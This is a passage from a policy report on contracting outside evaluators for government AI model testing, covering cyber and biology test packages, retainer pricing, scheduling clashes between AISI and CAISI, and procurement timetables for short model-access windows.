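| Package | Fixed content | Price | Start after notice | Results due |
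|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber test | 40 hacking tasks, ten attempts each | £25,000 | 2 working days | 2 working days |
| Full cyber test | 200 hacking tasks, ten attempts each; experts read 100 transcripts | £90,000 | 2 working days | 7 working days |
| Biological knowledge test | 600 questions, ten attempts each; experts rescore a sample | £30,000 | 2 working days | 3 working days |
| Laboratory study | Approved protocol with a set number of volunteers | £230,000 | 2 working days | 15 working days |

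The short cyber test would take about 27 hours to run, at two million tokens per attempt and a limit of 500,000 tokens per minute. It would leave little time for analysis, but an institute with a five-day window might prefer a small test to none.

Fixed packages work poorly when tests produce surprising results. If a model solves a hacking task by a method nobody expected, the experts may want several more days to see what else it can do. A rate card covers this extra work by setting a daily price for each type of specialist. An institute could add 20 flexible days at £1,200 each to any package, for a maximum of £24,000, and pay only for the days it used.

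The evaluator should count as having met its response time once the named specialists, or substitutes the institute has approved in advance, are available, even if the developer has not yet provided a working account. The deadline for results should run from the first working login. A small credit like those in cyber retainers would be a weak penalty for lateness, so the institute could instead withhold the standby fee for any month in which the evaluator missed the deadline.

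Acceptance should depend on the quality of the test, never on its result. For the full cyber test, AISI could require valid records for at least 95% of the attempts, an explanation of any that failed for technical reasons, and a second expert's agreement with most of the scores in a sample. It should pay the same whether the model solves every task or none. A bonus for finding a dangerous capability would encourage the evaluator to exaggerate, and withholding payment until the developer accepted the findings would encourage it to play them down.

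The contract also needs to limit changes. It might let the institute replace up to a fifth of the tasks and use the flexible days without renegotiating, but require a new price for larger changes. The limit protects the evaluator from doing two studies for the price of one. It also helps keep the package close to the work suppliers originally competed for, which matters under both American and British law.

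Developers sometimes postpone a model after the evaluator has cleared its schedule. Six specialists at £1,200 a day cost £7,200 for each day they wait, or £36,000 for a working week. Under Crown Commercial Service's standard terms for Cyber Security Services 3, a supplier gets extra time and its reasonable additional expenses if the buyer causes a failure to deliver and the supplier reports the problem within ten working days. A developer's delay might not count as the buyer's fault, so the contract should specify who pays. The institute could pay half the working rate for up to five days and then release the team.

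### When two institutes call in the same week

A retainer can fail to secure a team on time even if the evaluator acts in good faith. Suppose an evaluator has eight biologists, and AISI and CAISI each pay it a £300,000 retainer for a team of six. Both activate a laboratory study of the same new model on the same day, but the evaluator can staff only one at a time. If the first study starts two days later and each takes 15 working days, the second finishes 44 days after access opened, too late for a 30-day window.

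The risk of a clash is higher than the evaluator might have thought, because institutes call when developers release models and so tend to call together. If AISI and CAISI tested the same six models at the same time, they could clash six times a year, compared with about twice every three years if each called in six randomly chosen weeks.

An institute can ask for a team that no other client may use during its access windows. In this example, the evaluator would need 12 biologists to serve both clients, and would charge more. A cheaper option would be for the evaluator to give one institute priority and charge the other a lower fee. The second institute would then know that it needed a substitute, which it would not know if the evaluator had made both institutes the same promise.

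Keeping a second evaluator on a full retainer is expensive. If AISI paid two evaluators £300,000 each and used 100 days between them, the effective rate would be £7,200 a day. It could instead pay one evaluator a standby fee and agree optional packages with another, without a standby fee. The second might be slow to start, but AISI would already have settled the tests and prices.

The institutes could also share the £230,000 laboratory study, so that each would pay £115,000 and volunteers would go through it only once. CAISI and AISI have published joint assessments before, so this is realistic for some models. For an unreleased model, however, they would need the developer's permission to share the work and the results, and one government may want to test first, as the White House's request in September 2026 showed. They should therefore agree on a joint study in advance but keep separate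 options in case they cannot use it.

### From access to the first test

The timetable below compares four British routes for the laboratory study. In each, a developer opens access on Monday, day 0. AISI has its documents ready, and the developer's consent and the security checks are already settled, so the first test takes place two working days after AISI signs an order or sends a notice. The mini-competition uses RM6200, the direct award uses a framework that AISI would first have to set up, and the last column assumes an existing contract with an approved budget.

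| Day | New tender | Mini-competition | Direct award | Pre-funded package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Monday | Publish tender | Invite bids | Complete the order and confirm funds | Choose the package and confirm funds |
| 1, Tuesday | Bidding | Bidding | Check price, availability and conflicts | Send notice |
| 2, Wednesday | Bidding | Bidding | Publish award notice and sign | Set up accounts |
| 3, Thursday | Bidding | Bidding | Set up accounts | First test |
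| 4, Friday | Bidding | Bidding | First test | Testing |
| 10, Thursday | Bidding | Bids close | Testing | Testing |
| 11, Friday | Bidding | Assess bids and sign | Testing | Testing |
| 15, Tuesday | Bidding | First test | Testing | Testing |
| 23, Wednesday | Bidding | Testing | Testing | Study ends |
| 24, Thursday | Bidding | Testing | Study ends | – |
| 25, Friday | Bids close | Testing | – | – |
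| 28, Monday | Assess bids; standstill begins | Testing | – | – |
| 35, Monday | Standstill | Study ends | – | – |
| 38, Thursday | Sign | – | – | – |
| 42, Monday | First test | – | – | – |

The next table gives the calendar days left for testing when the access window closes.

| Access window | New tender | Mini-competition | Direct award | Pre-funded package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | None | None | 1 | 2 |
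| 14 days | None | None | 10 | 11 |
| 30 days | None | 15 | 26 | 27 |

In a five-day window, only the pre-funded package leaves enough time for the short cyber test. Both the package and the direct award allow a full cyber test within 14 days and a laboratory study within 30. The mini-competition allows a full cyber test within 30 days but not a laboratory study. A mini-competition under AISI's own framework, with three days for bids, could allow the laboratory study too. AISI would sign on day 4, the first test would be on day 8, and the study would end on day 28.

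The package costs £300,000 a year and is only one day faster than the direct award if the evaluator is available immediately, as the direct award column assumes. If the evaluator needed another ten working days to release its staff, the first test under a direct award would move from day 4 to day 18 and the laboratory study would end on day 38. The retainer is mainly for preventing that delay, so an institute that can find an available evaluator without paying a fee does not need a retainer.

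Two past British purchases were slower than this timetable. A £293,151 direct award for cyber evaluation and related work at AISI started on 1 February 2024, 17 days after the listed closing date (Contracts Finder, 2024). A £220,000 direct award to Prolific for a human uplift study started on 24 January 2024, 23 days after its listed award date (Contracts Finder, 2024), though that date was New Year's Day and may be a placeholder. Neither purchase used a framework, and the notices don't show whether either was urgent.

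Prolific's next contract, worth £1 million, shows that a quick decision does not guarantee a quick start. Bidding closed on 17 December 2024, according to DSIT's *PRJ_4673 Platform and Recruitment Support* (2025), and Contracts Finder (2025) gives the award date as 19 December. The order form published by DSIT gives the start date as 23 January 2025, 35 days after the award. Christmas probably explains some of the delay.

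The £5 million contract followed in August 2025, so Prolific received three contracts for similar services in 20 months. The first ended in March 2024, more than ten months before the second began. Optional studies in the first contract could have covered that gap, but AISI's department probably could not have added millions of pounds of options to a £220,000 award made without competition. It would have needed to hold the larger competition first.
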